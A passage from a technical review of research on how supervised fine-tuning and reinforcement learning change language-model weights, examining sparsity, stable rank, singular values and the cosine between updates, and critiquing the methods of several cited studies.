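| Nemotron 1.5B, long RL run | 0.5% | 33% | 36–38% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B, RL | 0.2% | 61% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, RL | 0.2% | 61% | 68% |
| Eurus-2-7B, RL | 0.1% | 78% | 75% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, RL | 0.1% | 78% | 54% |

DeepScaleR fits badly, and the smallest sizes are known to only one digit, so the predictions for them could be off by about ten points. Still, a formula that uses only the size of the update accounts for most of the difference between 0.6% and 75%. Most of the difference in sparsity between SFT and RL comes from a difference in update size, because the storage format hides small changes.

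We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the size of the updates for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which Qi and colleagues could not measure properly. Huan and colleagues trained both models from the same base on the same mathematics problems, using a larger model's worked solutions for SFT and only the final answers for RL. The base model averaged 27.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, the SFT model 49.8% and the RL model 53.8%. Zhu and colleagues found 18.8% of the weights unchanged after SFT and 68.3% after RL, which would correspond to updates of about 0.9% and 0.15%. If so, RL moved the weights roughly a sixth as far as SFT did and produced a slightly larger gain on the benchmarks.

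### Where the changes land

Five RL runs had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 in the query matrix of one middle layer, against 0.43 by chance. The other matrices in that layer averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Because the five runs used different data and RL variants, Zhu and colleagues interpret the overlap as a shared pattern that comes from the pretrained model.

But that chance level is too low, because small weights register changes more easily. The idealised model above shows how much overlap this produces when the updates themselves have nothing in common. With t = 0.0028/r, the chance that neither of two independent updates of equal size visibly changes a given weight is

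> P(neither) = (2/π) arctan( t² / √(1 + 2t²) )

If each run leaves 40% of the weights unchanged, as in the query matrix, t is about 0.73 and the probability that neither run changes a given weight is 22%, compared with 16% if each run changed weights at random positions. This raises the expected Jaccard overlap from 0.43 to about 0.55, close to the measured 0.58.

For the two DPO runs that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with different seeds, the same calculation predicts that 63% of the positions changed in one run would also change in the other. They measured 60.5%. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run (an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps), which differed in data, seed and algorithm. Of the positions changed in one run, 59% also changed in the other, and the overlap in the reverse direction was 33%, compared with 23% and 13% for random positions. The calculation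 gives about 75% and 42%, which is too high, partly because it ignores their tolerance, which discards many changes to small weights. Even so, these numbers give little reason to think that RL repeatedly finds a special subnetwork.

Two updates can change many of the same positions without pointing in a similar direction. In the calculation, the changed positions overlap by 0.55, although the expected cosine between the two updates is zero.

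The pattern within the matrices is better evidence of structure. Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs changed each position and saw stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. During a single run, the same rows and columns continued to have the most changes as the total grew. Rounding could produce stripes only if some rows or columns had smaller weights than others or received larger updates. Larger updates to certain rows or columns would be a real preference of the kind Zhu and colleagues have in mind.

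They also rotated some of the attention matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and reordered the attention heads in one of those layers, in a way that leaves the model's output exactly the same. When they trained with RL again, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to the random level in those two layers and stayed high everywhere else. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. But the overlap should also fall if the rotated layers learned exactly the same thing, because the same change to a layer's function then falls on different entries of the matrix. So we can't tell from the overlap in positions alone whether two runs learned the same change.

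To support their argument that the subnetwork matters, Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a PRIME run with all weights frozen except the 20% that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2 on a mathematics benchmark, against 69.8 for the original. Its weights matched the original's in 90.5% of positions, which they describe as nearly identical. But the starting model, before RL, already matched in about 80%, so roughly half of the weights that RL had changed ended up with a different value the second time, even if only slightly.

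### Full rank, but few strong directions

An update can leave most weights unchanged and still have almost full rank. For example, an update to only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes one weight in 4,096 but has full rank, because every row and column contains its own change. Scattered changes behave similarly. Rounding probably also raises the rank, since it adds small, irregular errors across the matrix, and even directions in which the update is very weak count towards the rank.

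The RL updates to the same models have nearly full rank but a low stable rank, a measure that discounts weak directions. Mukherjee and colleagues put the rank of DeepSeekMath's RL update at 99.4% of the maximum. Qi and colleagues find that its average stable rank is 18, whereas a random update to one of the model's square matrices would have a stable rank of about 1,000. For the PRIME update to Eurus-2-7B, the rank is 99.5% of the maximum and the average stable rank is 11. These RL updates change the weights in nearly every direction, but much more strongly in a few.

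SFT updates are usually more spread out. In eight of the ten models that had both stages, the SFT update has a higher stable rank than any later update, for example 64 against 18 for DeepSeekMath and 200 against 26 for Olmo 3 7B. In the two exceptions, the second stage was DPO. One of them, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had by far the smallest SFT update of the ten, at 0.6%, with a stable rank of 11. The largest SFT updates also tend to have high stable ranks, so the difference may again be partly due to how far the training went.

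### The dispute over singular values

The studies disagree most clearly about whether training changes the pretrained matrix's singular values, the factors by which it scales its singular directions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that SFT distorts them while RL preserves them. Qi and colleagues conclude that both methods leave them almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 between the lists of singular values before and after training.

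Both teams examined the same model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, so the disagreement has to come from how they measured the change. Zhu and colleagues divide the norm of the change in the singular values by the norm of the original singular values. If training increased every singular value by 10%, this measure would be 0.1, but the cosine would be exactly 1 because it ignores scale. The cosine also depends mostly on the largest singular values, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge.

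A second measure in the study shows a large difference between the SFT and RL stages, even though the overall profile of singular values keeps its shape. The measure is the largest change in any of a matrix's singular values, divided by that matrix's largest singular value before training. Its average across matrices is 8.6% for Klear-Reasoner's SFT stage and 0.02% for its RL stage. The average never exceeds 0.03% for any of the RL and DPO updates, excluding two with doubtful starting models, while for the SFT updates it ranges from 0.04% to 8.6%.

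Much of this difference has to exist for a purely mathematical reason. The list of singular values can never move further than the matrix itself, so

> ‖σ(W + ΔW) − σ(W)‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖

where σ( ) is the ordered list. An RL update of 0.2% can therefore shift the singular values by at most 0.2% by the measure of Zhu and colleagues, whatever its direction. The SFT update to the same model, at 29%, has far more room. To show that RL preserves the spectrum for some reason other than its size, we would need to know that it shifts the singular values less than a random update of equal length.

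Dividing the diagonal part of the update, in coordinates taken from the pretrained matrix, by the update's length allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the update's size. The diagonal holds 0.1% or less of the squared length for most RL updates, and 0.5% at most. Klear-Reasoner's RL update puts 0.1% there, while a random update to the same matrices would put only about 0.02%, so RL does not seem to avoid the diagonal in this model.

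SFT looks much the same in most cases. Eight of its ten updates, again leaving out the doubtful pair, have a diagonal share of 0.7% or less. The other two are Klear-Reasoner with 15% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 20%, both products of heavy training on the outputs of stronger models. (Removing this part hurt performance badly only in the second.)

He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, examined the same distilled model and an instruction-tuned one. They divided each singular value after training by its value before training, and found nearly the same ratio throughout the model, except for the smallest singular values. The distilled model's attention output matrices also differed, with consistently higher ratios. Qi and colleagues also see a nearly uniform shift where the diagonal part is large. This explains how the singular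 values can change visibly while the cosine stays near 1. He and Cao's main study covers only supervised training, so it provides little evidence about RL.

A large diagonal part also doesn't necessarily mean that singular values changed. If training only rotates an output direction by 30°, the singular value stays the same, but the output along the original direction shrinks by 13%, and this difference appears on the diagonal in the old coordinates.

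### Does RL avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues claim, more specifically, that SFT targets the principal directions and RL avoids them. They rebuild each pretrained matrix from its principal directions alone and call the largest entries of the result principal weights. RL changes principal weights less often than chance would predict, and the smallest weights more often. They report the same pattern in models trained as agents and in models trained with DPO.

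Rounding is a serious problem for this test. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger changes to survive rounding. In the idealised model, where the update favours no particular weights and 60% of the weights visibly change, the larger half of the weights receives only about a third of the visible changes. Zhu and colleagues recognise that small weights are easier to change. When they exclude the principal weights that are also small, the overlap falls further below chance. They present this as stronger evidence of avoidance, but rounding would have the same effect, because changes are hardest to see in the large principal weights that remain. A fairer test would compare the unrounded updates, or at least compare principal weights with other weights of the same size.

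Counting which weights changed reveals almost nothing about whether SFT targets principal weights. Klear-Reasoner's SFT changed 99.4% of the stored weights, so if half of all weights count as principal, between 49.7% and 50.3% of the changed weights must be principal, regardless of where the largest changes were. Zhu and colleagues mostly cite earlier work on efficient fine-tuning to support the claim that SFT targets principal weights.

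Their other evidence is that Klear-Reasoner's top singular subspaces rotated much further during SFT than during RL. As with the singular values, the size of the update limits how much they can change. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between the last singular value kept and the next one. The SFT update is about 145 times as large as the RL update, so the greater rotation is unsurprising.

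*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* reports the opposite, that SFT and RL rotate the singular vectors in virtually the same way. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game that requires arithmetic, first with SFT and then with RL. Singular values hardly changed in either stage. In the example matrix, the rotation angles rose from 25° to 30° for the leading directions towards 90° for later ones, and the SFT and RL curves coincided. But the RL run started from the SFT model. If both sets of angles are measured from the base model, as the study's definition suggests, the RL curve includes the rotation from SFT and would match the SFT curve even if RL had rotated nothing. The paper is also an early draft that still contains to-do notes, so it is weak evidence against the other measurements.

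He and Cao found another regularity, which they consider a law of post-training. The input directions and output directions of each matrix rotate by nearly the same amounts in the same pattern. They checked this against a model pretrained on different data, which showed no such match. It may nevertheless be a property of small updates in general. Take two routes with strengths σᵢ and σⱼ, and let P be the update in pretrained coordinates. For a small update, the rotation that mixes the two routes satisfies

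> average of output and input rotation = (Pᵢⱼ + Pⱼᵢ) / 2(σⱼ − σᵢ)
>
> difference between them = (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

With strengths of 10 and 10.1, the first denominator is 0.2 and the second is 20.1, so the two rotations will usually agree to within a few percent even if P is random. Large matrices have many routes with nearly equal strengths, and these routes mix most easily. The right control would be a random update of the same length, not a model with different pretraining.

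### Updates of similar size

Update size strongly affects these measurements, so the most useful comparisons are between updates of similar size. Qi and colleagues' collection has a few. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT on given answers moved the weights by 0.6%, while RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, moved them by 0.5%. The largest singular-value shift was 0.04% for SFT and 0.02% for RAFT, and both diagonal shares round to zero. The stable rank was 11 for SFT and 21 for RAFT, so the SFT update was more concentrated, contrary to the usual pattern. On another base model, Zephyr's DPO update moved the weights by 0.7%, shifted the singular values by 0.03% and had a stable rank of 27.

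These are only three updates, and none comes from RL with sampled answers and advantages. The closest such run, PPO on the same Qwen base, moved the weights by 0.1%, with a stable rank of 30. It also improved the model most, from 35.8 to 50.1 on the five mathematics benchmarks, while SFT reached 43.5 and RAFT 44.6.

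## Released models: the angle between SFT and RL updates

RL usually moves the weights a much shorter distance than SFT does, but it could still move them in the same direction. Qi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of directions in released models. Their collection has 12 training chains, each consisting of a base model and the models that developers trained from it. The models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the base models come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek, MiMo and OLMo families.

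The cosines below are medians of the off-diagonal cosine, which leaves out between a quarter and well over half of these updates' squared length.

### Sequential comparisons

In ten of the chains, developers continued training from the SFT model. Two of those chains have two later models, which gives twelve comparisons. The median cosine between the SFT update and the later update was below 0.008 in all twelve, so the angle was within half a degree of 90°. Qi and colleagues list the later training as RL in seven cases, DPO in three, and DPO followed by RL in two.

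Six of the twelve cosines were significantly below zero, three were slightly but significantly above it, and three were indistinguishable from chance. Even very small cosines can be significant here, because the median over 200 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 varies by only about 0.00002 by chance. Qi and colleagues report that the negative sign is consistent across matrices, which is more informative than significance.

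### How much of SFT does RL reverse?

Qi and colleagues interpret the negative cosines as partial reversal, meaning that RL moves the weights slightly back towards the base model. We can work out how far from the cosine and the two lengths:

> fraction of the SFT update undone = −cos × ‖RL update‖ / ‖SFT update‖

The later updates are 0.004 to 0.17 times as long as the total change from the base model, which is almost the same length as the SFT update. Even if the longest later update had a cosine of −0.008 with the SFT update, it would undo only about 0.14% of the SFT update.

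However, a tiny negative cosine doesn't rule out that RL mostly reverses something SFT did. Suppose the SFT update consists of two perpendicular parts, p and q, and that RL removes p exactly and does nothing else. The RL update is then −p, and

> cos = −‖p‖ / ‖SFT update‖ = −‖RL update‖ / ‖SFT update‖

In Klear-Reasoner-8B, the SFT update is about 145 times as long as the RL update. An RL stage that only undid part of SFT could therefore have a cosine of just −0.007, which is within the reported range. In DeepSeekMath, the SFT update is only about 15 times as long, so such a stage would have a cosine of −0.07 or lower, which the reported values rule out.

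There is some behavioural evidence of reversal. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game where the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the generalisation test. During SFT, accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL then recovered some of the lost accuracy, but generally didn't raise it above the earlier peak, and the recovery only occurred when RL started from an intermediate range of SFT checkpoints.

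They saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on reasoning traces and then with RL on mathematics problems. The model's average score on six benchmarks outside the training domain fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6 after RL.

Jin and colleagues find that both the forgetting and the recovery correlate with rotations of the singular vectors, and Qi and colleagues consider the negative cosines they found consistent with this. But RL could restore an ability without moving any weights back if the model learned another way to produce the right answers. A more direct test would compare the RL update with only the part of the SFT update that came after the peak, since that is when the model lost the ability.

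The negative cosines could also arise because RL started from a slightly different checkpoint than the released SFT model. For updates as long as DeepSeekMath's, a difference of about 0.025% of the length of the weights, or about an eighth of the length of the RL update, would be enough to produce a cosine of −0.001.

### Parallel comparisons

Qi and colleagues also compared eight pairs of updates from separate runs that started from the same model. With one exception, the cosine was between 0.009 and 0.146 for SFT against RL, and between 0.003 and 0.037 for RL against RL. The only pair of SFT updates had a cosine of 0.022. All of these values are above chance.

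These figures suggest that we can infer little about an update's direction from whether it came from SFT or RL. Some pairs of RL updates were less alike than some pairs of one SFT and one RL update. But the sample is small, and the runs differ in data and training recipe. The comparison also includes no repeated runs, so we don't know how high a cosine to expect even when the method and kind of data are the same. When Altaf repeated runs on a small Qwen model with fresh data of the same kind, the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.19, so 0.146 may not be low for two long and noisy training runs.

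Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) held more of these factors fixed in another parallel comparison, *Decouple before Integration*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and with RLVR on the same dataset. The SFT update was about 30 times as long as the RLVR update. The two updates moved 44.91% of the weights in opposite directions, which they describe as severe interference.

But two unrelated updates would disagree on about half of the signs, so 45% is no worse than chance. The lower figure may reflect slight agreement, but weights that one run left unchanged can't conflict and could also have lowered it. Among the tenth of the weights that RLVR changed most, 48.33% had opposite signs, which is even closer to chance.

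Yuan and colleagues reduce the conflict among those weights to 7.1% by keeping only the largest 10% of the SFT changes and setting the rest to zero. Most of this reduction occurs simply because fewer changes remain. Keeping a random 10% of the changes in an unrelated SFT update would leave only 5% of the weights in conflict. The 7.1% result is higher, which suggests that the largest SFT and RLVR changes fall on the same weights more often than they would by chance.

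### The exception: a cosine of 0.98

The remaining pair, the 14-billion-parameter models from Huan and colleagues, has a cosine of 0.982. Qi and colleagues conclude that when developers match the data and compute, the choice between SFT and RL has almost no effect on the direction of the update. They also take this as evidence that the near-orthogonality in sequential training isn't intrinsic to the two methods.

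Qi and colleagues probably used the wrong starting model to reach this conclusion. They measured both updates relative to Qwen3-14B, but Huan and colleagues trained both models from Qwen3-14B-Base.

The mistake would be easy to make because the paper's abstract refers only to "Qwen3-14B models". The model cards also list different base models, "qwen3-14b" for *UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL* and Qwen3-14B-Base for *UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT*.

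*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu and colleagues) still provides the strongest evidence: 68.3% of the RL model's stored weights are identical to those of Qwen3-14B-Base. A random difference of 8.25%, the reported length of the RL update, would leave only about 2% of them identical, according to the rounding formula from the previous section.

The cosine also matches the ratio of the two update lengths (0.0825/0.084 = 0.982), as it should if the RL update is almost entirely a shared offset. The match is approximate, because the published lengths are rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.976 to 0.988. Still, if the two runs had learned the same thing, there would be no particular reason for the cosine to match this ratio.

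The web research agent, whose update Qi and colleagues measured from Qwen3-8B-Base, appears to have the same problem. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, write that they trained their research agent from Qwen3-8B. They don't name the released checkpoint, so this case is less certain. But by several of Qi and colleagues' own measurements, the two doubtful RL updates resemble each other and the 14-billion-parameter SFT update much more than they resemble the other RL updates that started from a base model:

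| Measurement | 14B model, SFT | 14B model, RL | 8B research agent, RL | Four other RL runs from a base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length relative to the weights | 8.4% | 8.25% | 8.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Largest shift in a singular value | 1.29% | 1.29% | 1.29% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Average stable rank | 197 | 202 | 193 | 7–30 |
| Share of squared length on the diagonal | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 0–0.2% |

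The updates are surprisingly similar for a mathematics run and a web research run on models of different sizes. The similarity makes sense if both updates consist mostly of the changes Qwen's developers made when they turned their base models into Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

The second mismatch could affect the other parallel comparisons too. Klear-Reasoner's SFT started from Qwen3-8B-Base, so Qi and colleagues may have paired it with the research agent as an example of SFT against RL. In such a pair, the measured RL update would mostly reflect Qwen's post-training, so the cosine would be weak evidence about RL.

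We inferred all of this from published tables, and can test it by subtracting Qwen3-14B-Base from both 14-billion-parameter models and recomputing the cosine. If the inference is right, the RL update should shrink from 8.25% of the length of the weights to roughly 0.15%, and the SFT update from 8.4% to between 1% and 2%. We can't predict the new cosine from the published numbers, because rounding affects them more than such a short RL update does. If the cosine stayed near 0.98, Qi and colleagues would be right about this pair after all.

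Even then, it would not rule out that the training method matters when the data are the same, because Huan and colleagues gave the two runs the same problems but different answers to learn from.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the base model scored 69.2, the RL model 70.0 and the SFT model 42.3. The published lengths and cosine imply that the two trained models' weights differ by about 1.6% of the weights' length, more than three times the largest update in the four other RL runs. Updates this large can have a cosine of 0.98 and still produce models that behave very differently.

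### Does the starting point explain the right angle?

Qi and colleagues propose that sequential updates are nearly orthogonal mainly because RL starts from the SFT model and moves into directions that SFT left unused. The evidence for this is much weaker without the exception.

Whether RL starts from the base model or the SFT model may affect the angle somewhat. The lowest cosine between separately trained SFT and RL updates, 0.009, is slightly above the highest in the sequential comparisons. One plausible reason is that a base model learns some of the same things from SFT and RL, such as how to lay out a solution. An SFT model has already learned them, so the RL update that follows doesn't include that shared part.

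But the updates are also nearly orthogonal when SFT and RL are run separately from the base model. Even the most closely aligned pair, with a cosine of 0.146, is 82° apart, and only about 2% of the RL update's squared length lies along the SFT update. Starting RL from the SFT model might explain why the cosine falls from a few hundredths to almost zero, but not why it is already so low in separate runs.

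Tang and colleagues instead attribute the near-orthogonality to the two training methods themselves. They also find it when the SFT and RL updates come from different sets of documents, so the RL run didn't start from the SFT model it is compared with. This counts against the idea that RL only avoids the directions used by its own SFT stage. But the RL run still started from another SFT model, which may already have learned whatever SFT and RL would otherwise both teach.

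The answers used for training may affect the angle between SFT and RL updates more than the starting point or the algorithm does. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* compares LoRA updates that all start from the same Qwen3-4B model. Even without a preceding SFT stage, GRPO gave an update nearly perpendicular to the SFT update when the model generated new answers during training. When GRPO used a fixed set of answers, the cosine between its update and those from SFT or its close variants was 0.71 to 0.80.

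Two chains in Qi and colleagues' collection, MiMo and Eurus-2, better isolate the effect of RL's starting point. The developers of each released one model trained with RL from the base model and another trained with RL from the SFT model, so we can compare both RL updates in each chain with the same SFT update. If the starting point matters as much as Qi and colleagues propose, the RL update from the base model should be clearly closer to the SFT update in both chains.

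## Controlled training runs: what changes when one factor is held fixed

Researchers who run SFT and RL themselves can hold fixed some of the factors that vary between released models, such as the data, learning rate and starting point. But most experiments so far still change several things at once when switching from SFT to RL, and few measure the angle between the two updates.

### SFT and RL on the same documents

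Tang and colleagues measured the angle between the SFT and RL updates in three sets of runs on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They first used SFT to teach the model short passages (SQuAD), long documents (LooGLE) or descriptions of software tools (ToolBench). They then used RL to train it to answer questions or complete tasks without seeing that material. For SQuAD and LooGLE they used GRPO, with another language model judging the answers, and for ToolBench they used PPO with simulated tools. The average cosines were −0.0019, −0.0018 and −0.0020.

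Because these values are so similar, the result probably doesn't depend on GRPO or on one kind of reward. But all three experiments use the same model family and the same order of training.

The values are small but not zero. If the average covers the 196 attention and feed-forward matrices of such a model, its standard deviation for pairs of independent random updates should be only about 0.00003. The LooGLE value of −0.0018 is then about 60 standard deviations below zero. It would still be about six standard deviations below zero if both updates changed only the same 1% of entries, so the updates probably oppose each other very slightly.

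On LooGLE, Tang and colleagues also compared updates from different documents. The cosines between SFT and RL updates were −0.0007 and −0.0011, compared with 0.031 between two SFT updates and 0.026 between two RL updates. The two RL runs started from different SFT models, so two updates can still agree slightly when their starting points differ.

Cosines of 0.031 and 0.026 correspond to angles of 88.2° and 88.5°. The angle between two SFT updates differs by only about two degrees from the angle between an SFT update and an RL update, although Tang and colleagues describe the first pair as sharing a subspace and the second as using separate ones.

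Even updates from the same method agree only slightly, and we can partly correct for this as we did with Altaf's runs. The highest cosine we could expect between SFT and RL is √(0.031 × 0.026), or about 0.028. Dividing the two cross-document values by this ceiling gives −0.02 and −0.04. So the component the SFT updates share seems nearly perpendicular to the component the RL updates share. This supports the geometric part of Tang and colleagues' claim, although the correction is rough because it treats averages over many matrices as if they came from one.

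The same numbers give less support to the idea of a skill vector that is independent of the documents. The cosine between RL updates from two different sets of documents is 0.026, which implies that about 97% of an update's squared length is not shared. Much of the difference may be noise that would also appear between repeated runs on the same documents, and a small shared part could still carry the skill.

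### What still differs between the two stages

Tang and colleagues used very different learning rates across stages. On LooGLE, the two SFT phases had peak learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00002, while GRPO used 0.000001. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of an update, but the learning rate can also affect the update's direction, for example through rounding.

The data and the format of the answers also differ. In the first SFT phase, the model learned to summarise passages and to reconstruct them from summaries. In the second, it learned to answer questions, as it later did in RL. The reported SFT update combines both phases. Comparing the RL update with the second phase alone would hold the question format fixed, and would require only the weights from the end of the first phase.

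The model being trained wrote all of the SFT data for LooGLE, so another writer's style can't explain why the SFT and RL updates are nearly perpendicular here. But the data were still off-policy in content. The model wrote them with the documents in view, and SFT then trained it to produce the facts without the documents, which it would rarely have done by itself.

SFT updates from two different sets of documents have a low cosine with each other, so keeping an RL update orthogonal to one would barely limit how closely it could align with the other. Yet the cosine between SFT and RL updates stays near zero even when the two are trained on different documents. This strengthens the earlier argument that RL updates aren't only orthogonal to the directions used by their own SFT stage.

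The starting point could still matter, because every RL run followed some SFT. To test this, Tang and colleagues could run RL directly from the original model on the same questions and measure the cosine between that update and the SFT update. If the cosine rose to several hundredths, the order of training would explain much of the result. If it stayed near zero, the explanation would have to involve the objective, the data or the learning rate.

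### RL updates for different tasks

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu and colleagues compared tasks within each method rather than comparing SFT with RL directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, separately on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles. For the weight analysis, they used LoRA and started every run from the same model. The cosines between RL updates for different tasks averaged about 0.00001, while those between SFT updates ranged from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value. Some SFT cosines were negative, including the one between mathematics and code.

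The cosine between the RL updates for mathematics and science is no larger than expected by chance. The model's main weight matrices have about 1.3 billion entries, so the cosine between two independent random updates to all of them would typically differ from zero by about 0.00003. If LoRA covered only some of the matrices, the chance level would be higher.

RL on mathematics raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, and RL on logic puzzles raised it to 41.0%. Both updates changed something that also helps with science, although each is perpendicular to the science update. The cosine could be near zero despite this overlap if the model can improve in the same way through different weights, or if most of each update is noise.

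Zhu and colleagues don't report cosines for repeated runs of one task, so we can't tell how much of the near-zero value comes from noise. If the updates from two RL runs on the same mathematics problems also had a cosine of 0.00001, we could learn nothing about tasks from the result.

### Could LoRA or the learning rate explain the contrast?

In their training details, Zhu and colleagues report the LoRA rank (64) and scaling constant (32), but not how they initialised the matrices or whether the runs shared a random seed. This matters because LoRA's random starting matrix (usually A, with B set to zero) can lower the cosine between two runs.

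A rough calculation shows how much the seed could matter. Suppose that A stays at its random starting values and B moves in the direction of the gradient. If two runs share the same A, the cosine between their updates is about the same as the cosine between their gradients. If they start from different A matrices, then for a rank r and d inputs

> cosine between updates ≈ cosine between gradients × r / (r + d)

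Most of this model's matrices have 1,536 inputs, so at rank 64 the factor is 0.04. Different seeds could therefore shrink the cosine about 25-fold, and more in the matrices with 8,960 inputs. This is only a guide, because in real training A also changes and the optimizer rescales the gradients.

The SFT runs probably shared a starting matrix. In the LoRA experiments on Qwen3-4B discussed earlier, SFT runs that differed only in their seed had cosines of at most 0.36, so cosines close to 1 between different tasks would be surprising without a shared start. We don't know whether the RL runs shared one too. Zhu and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory for SFT and VeRL for RL, so the seeds may well have worked differently. Even so, the SFT cosines are at least 10,000 times as large as the RL cosines, and a factor of 25 can't explain the whole difference.

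The learning rates were much closer than in Tang and colleagues' runs, at 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000003 for RL. The updates' average lengths were about 7.4 and 0.03, a ratio of nearly 250, so the learning rate alone can't explain the difference in length either. Length also depends on the number of training steps and how consistent their direction is. A thousand equal steps in one direction move the weights about 30 times as far as a thousand steps of the same size in random directions.

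The lengths themselves are hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report that about 20% of the weights changed by more than 0.00001 in RL. If 20% of all 1.3 billion weights changed by that much, the update would have a length of at least 0.16, more than five times the reported value. The lengths may be averages per matrix, or LoRA may have covered only part of the model. Either way, the lengths shouldn't be compared with those from other studies.

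The training data may also explain the high cosines between SFT updates. In all four SFT runs, the model learned from long reasoning traces written by stronger models, so part of every update may reflect the style of those traces. The RL runs had no shared text to imitate. SFT on the model's own correct answers in each task would show whether the similarity comes from the SFT objective or from the stronger models' writing.

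### Two conflicting values for RL against RL

The table puts the two studies next to the released models from Qi and colleagues' collection, excluding the pair with the doubtful starting model.

| Comparison | SFT and SFT | RL and RL | SFT and RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues, different documents | 0.031 | 0.026 | −0.0007 and −0.0011 |
| Zhu and colleagues, different tasks | 0.1 to 1 in size | about 0.00001 | not compared |
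| Qi and colleagues, separate runs from one model | 0.022 | 0.003 to 0.037 | 0.009 to 0.146 |

The RL values in the first two rows differ by a factor of about 2,600. Some of this gap may come from the tasks themselves, since Tang and colleagues trained two models to answer the same kind of question about different documents, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained on four kinds of problem. But the studies also differ in the model, the use of LoRA, the starting points and the way of combining matrices.

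The two studies also rely on different properties of RL updates. Tang and colleagues want to reuse one update elsewhere, which requires updates from different documents to have something in common. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL updates for different tasks can coexist because they have almost nothing in common. They could both be right if RL updates are similar within one kind of task but not across kinds, though neither study tested this.

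*Sparsity Curse* (2026), which studies the merging of RL-trained models, supports Zhu and colleagues' view. It compares pairs of models layer by layer and concludes that SFT models converge on shared principal directions, while different RL models take random shortcuts through weight space. Tang and colleagues' results don't show this contrast, since their two SFT updates are barely more similar to each other than their two RL updates are. It is therefore too early to treat near-orthogonality between tasks as a general property of RL.

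### Changing SFT into RL one step at a time

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, separated the ingredients more carefully. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. For each model and learning rate, they kept the prompts, batch size and optimizer settings the same and compared four methods:

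- SFT on the reference solutions.
- Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains on the model's own correct answers.
- RFT with a baseline (RFT-B), which uses the same stored answers as RFT but subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's weight.
- GRPO, which samples new answers during training and adds a few other changes, such as clipping.

They measured how evenly an update spreads over its directions with the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the update's squared length in its i-th direction, then

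> effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

With a LoRA rank of 16, this measure ranges from 1, when the whole update lies along one direction, to 16, when all 16 directions are equally strong. For four directions with strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 2.3.

Under GRPO, the effective rank fell throughout training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but began to rise after about 25 steps at the intermediate rates, from 0.00005 to 0.0005. RFT behaved like SFT, and RFT-B behaved like GRPO. So the difference between the two patterns appeared when Liu and colleagues subtracted the baseline. Replacing the reference solutions with the model's own answers had little effect on this measure, as did sampling new answers during training.

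Equal learning rates don't always make for a fair comparison, however. In separate runs with the standard Adam optimizer, Liu and colleagues report the following GSM8K accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Learning rate | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000005 | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| 0.00005 | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.0005 | 42.7% | 0.15% |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 0% |

At 0.0005, SFT still works but the GRPO-trained model can no longer solve the problems, so we can learn little about successful RL from the shape of its update. The comparison at 0.00005 is much better because both methods reach about the same accuracy, and the contrast in effective rank already appears there.

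Adding the baseline also changes several things at once. If three of four sampled answers are correct, RFT weights the answers 1, 1, 1 and 0, while RFT-B weights them 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. With RFT-B, the model therefore learns to avoid the wrong answer, and the right answers count for less. If all four are correct, the prompt contributes nothing to the RFT-B update. The experiment doesn't separate these changes, so we can't tell which one concentrates the update.

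Liu and colleagues also measured how quickly the update's directions rotated by comparing each later update with the same run's update at step 5. At low learning rates, GRPO and RFT-B rotated the output directions faster than SFT and RFT did, and the gap narrowed at higher rates. Reversing the LoRA initialisation, so that B started random and A started at zero, moved the faster rotation to the input directions. The extra rotation under RL therefore appears with both initialisations, but the initialisation determines which side of the matrix rotates most.

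These measurements compare a run only with itself. A GRPO update could rotate quickly and still end up close to the SFT update, or hardly rotate and stay perpendicular to it. The study therefore shows that the baseline affects the shape of LoRA updates, but does not establish whether it affects the angle between the SFT and RL updates.

### Whose answers does the model learn from?

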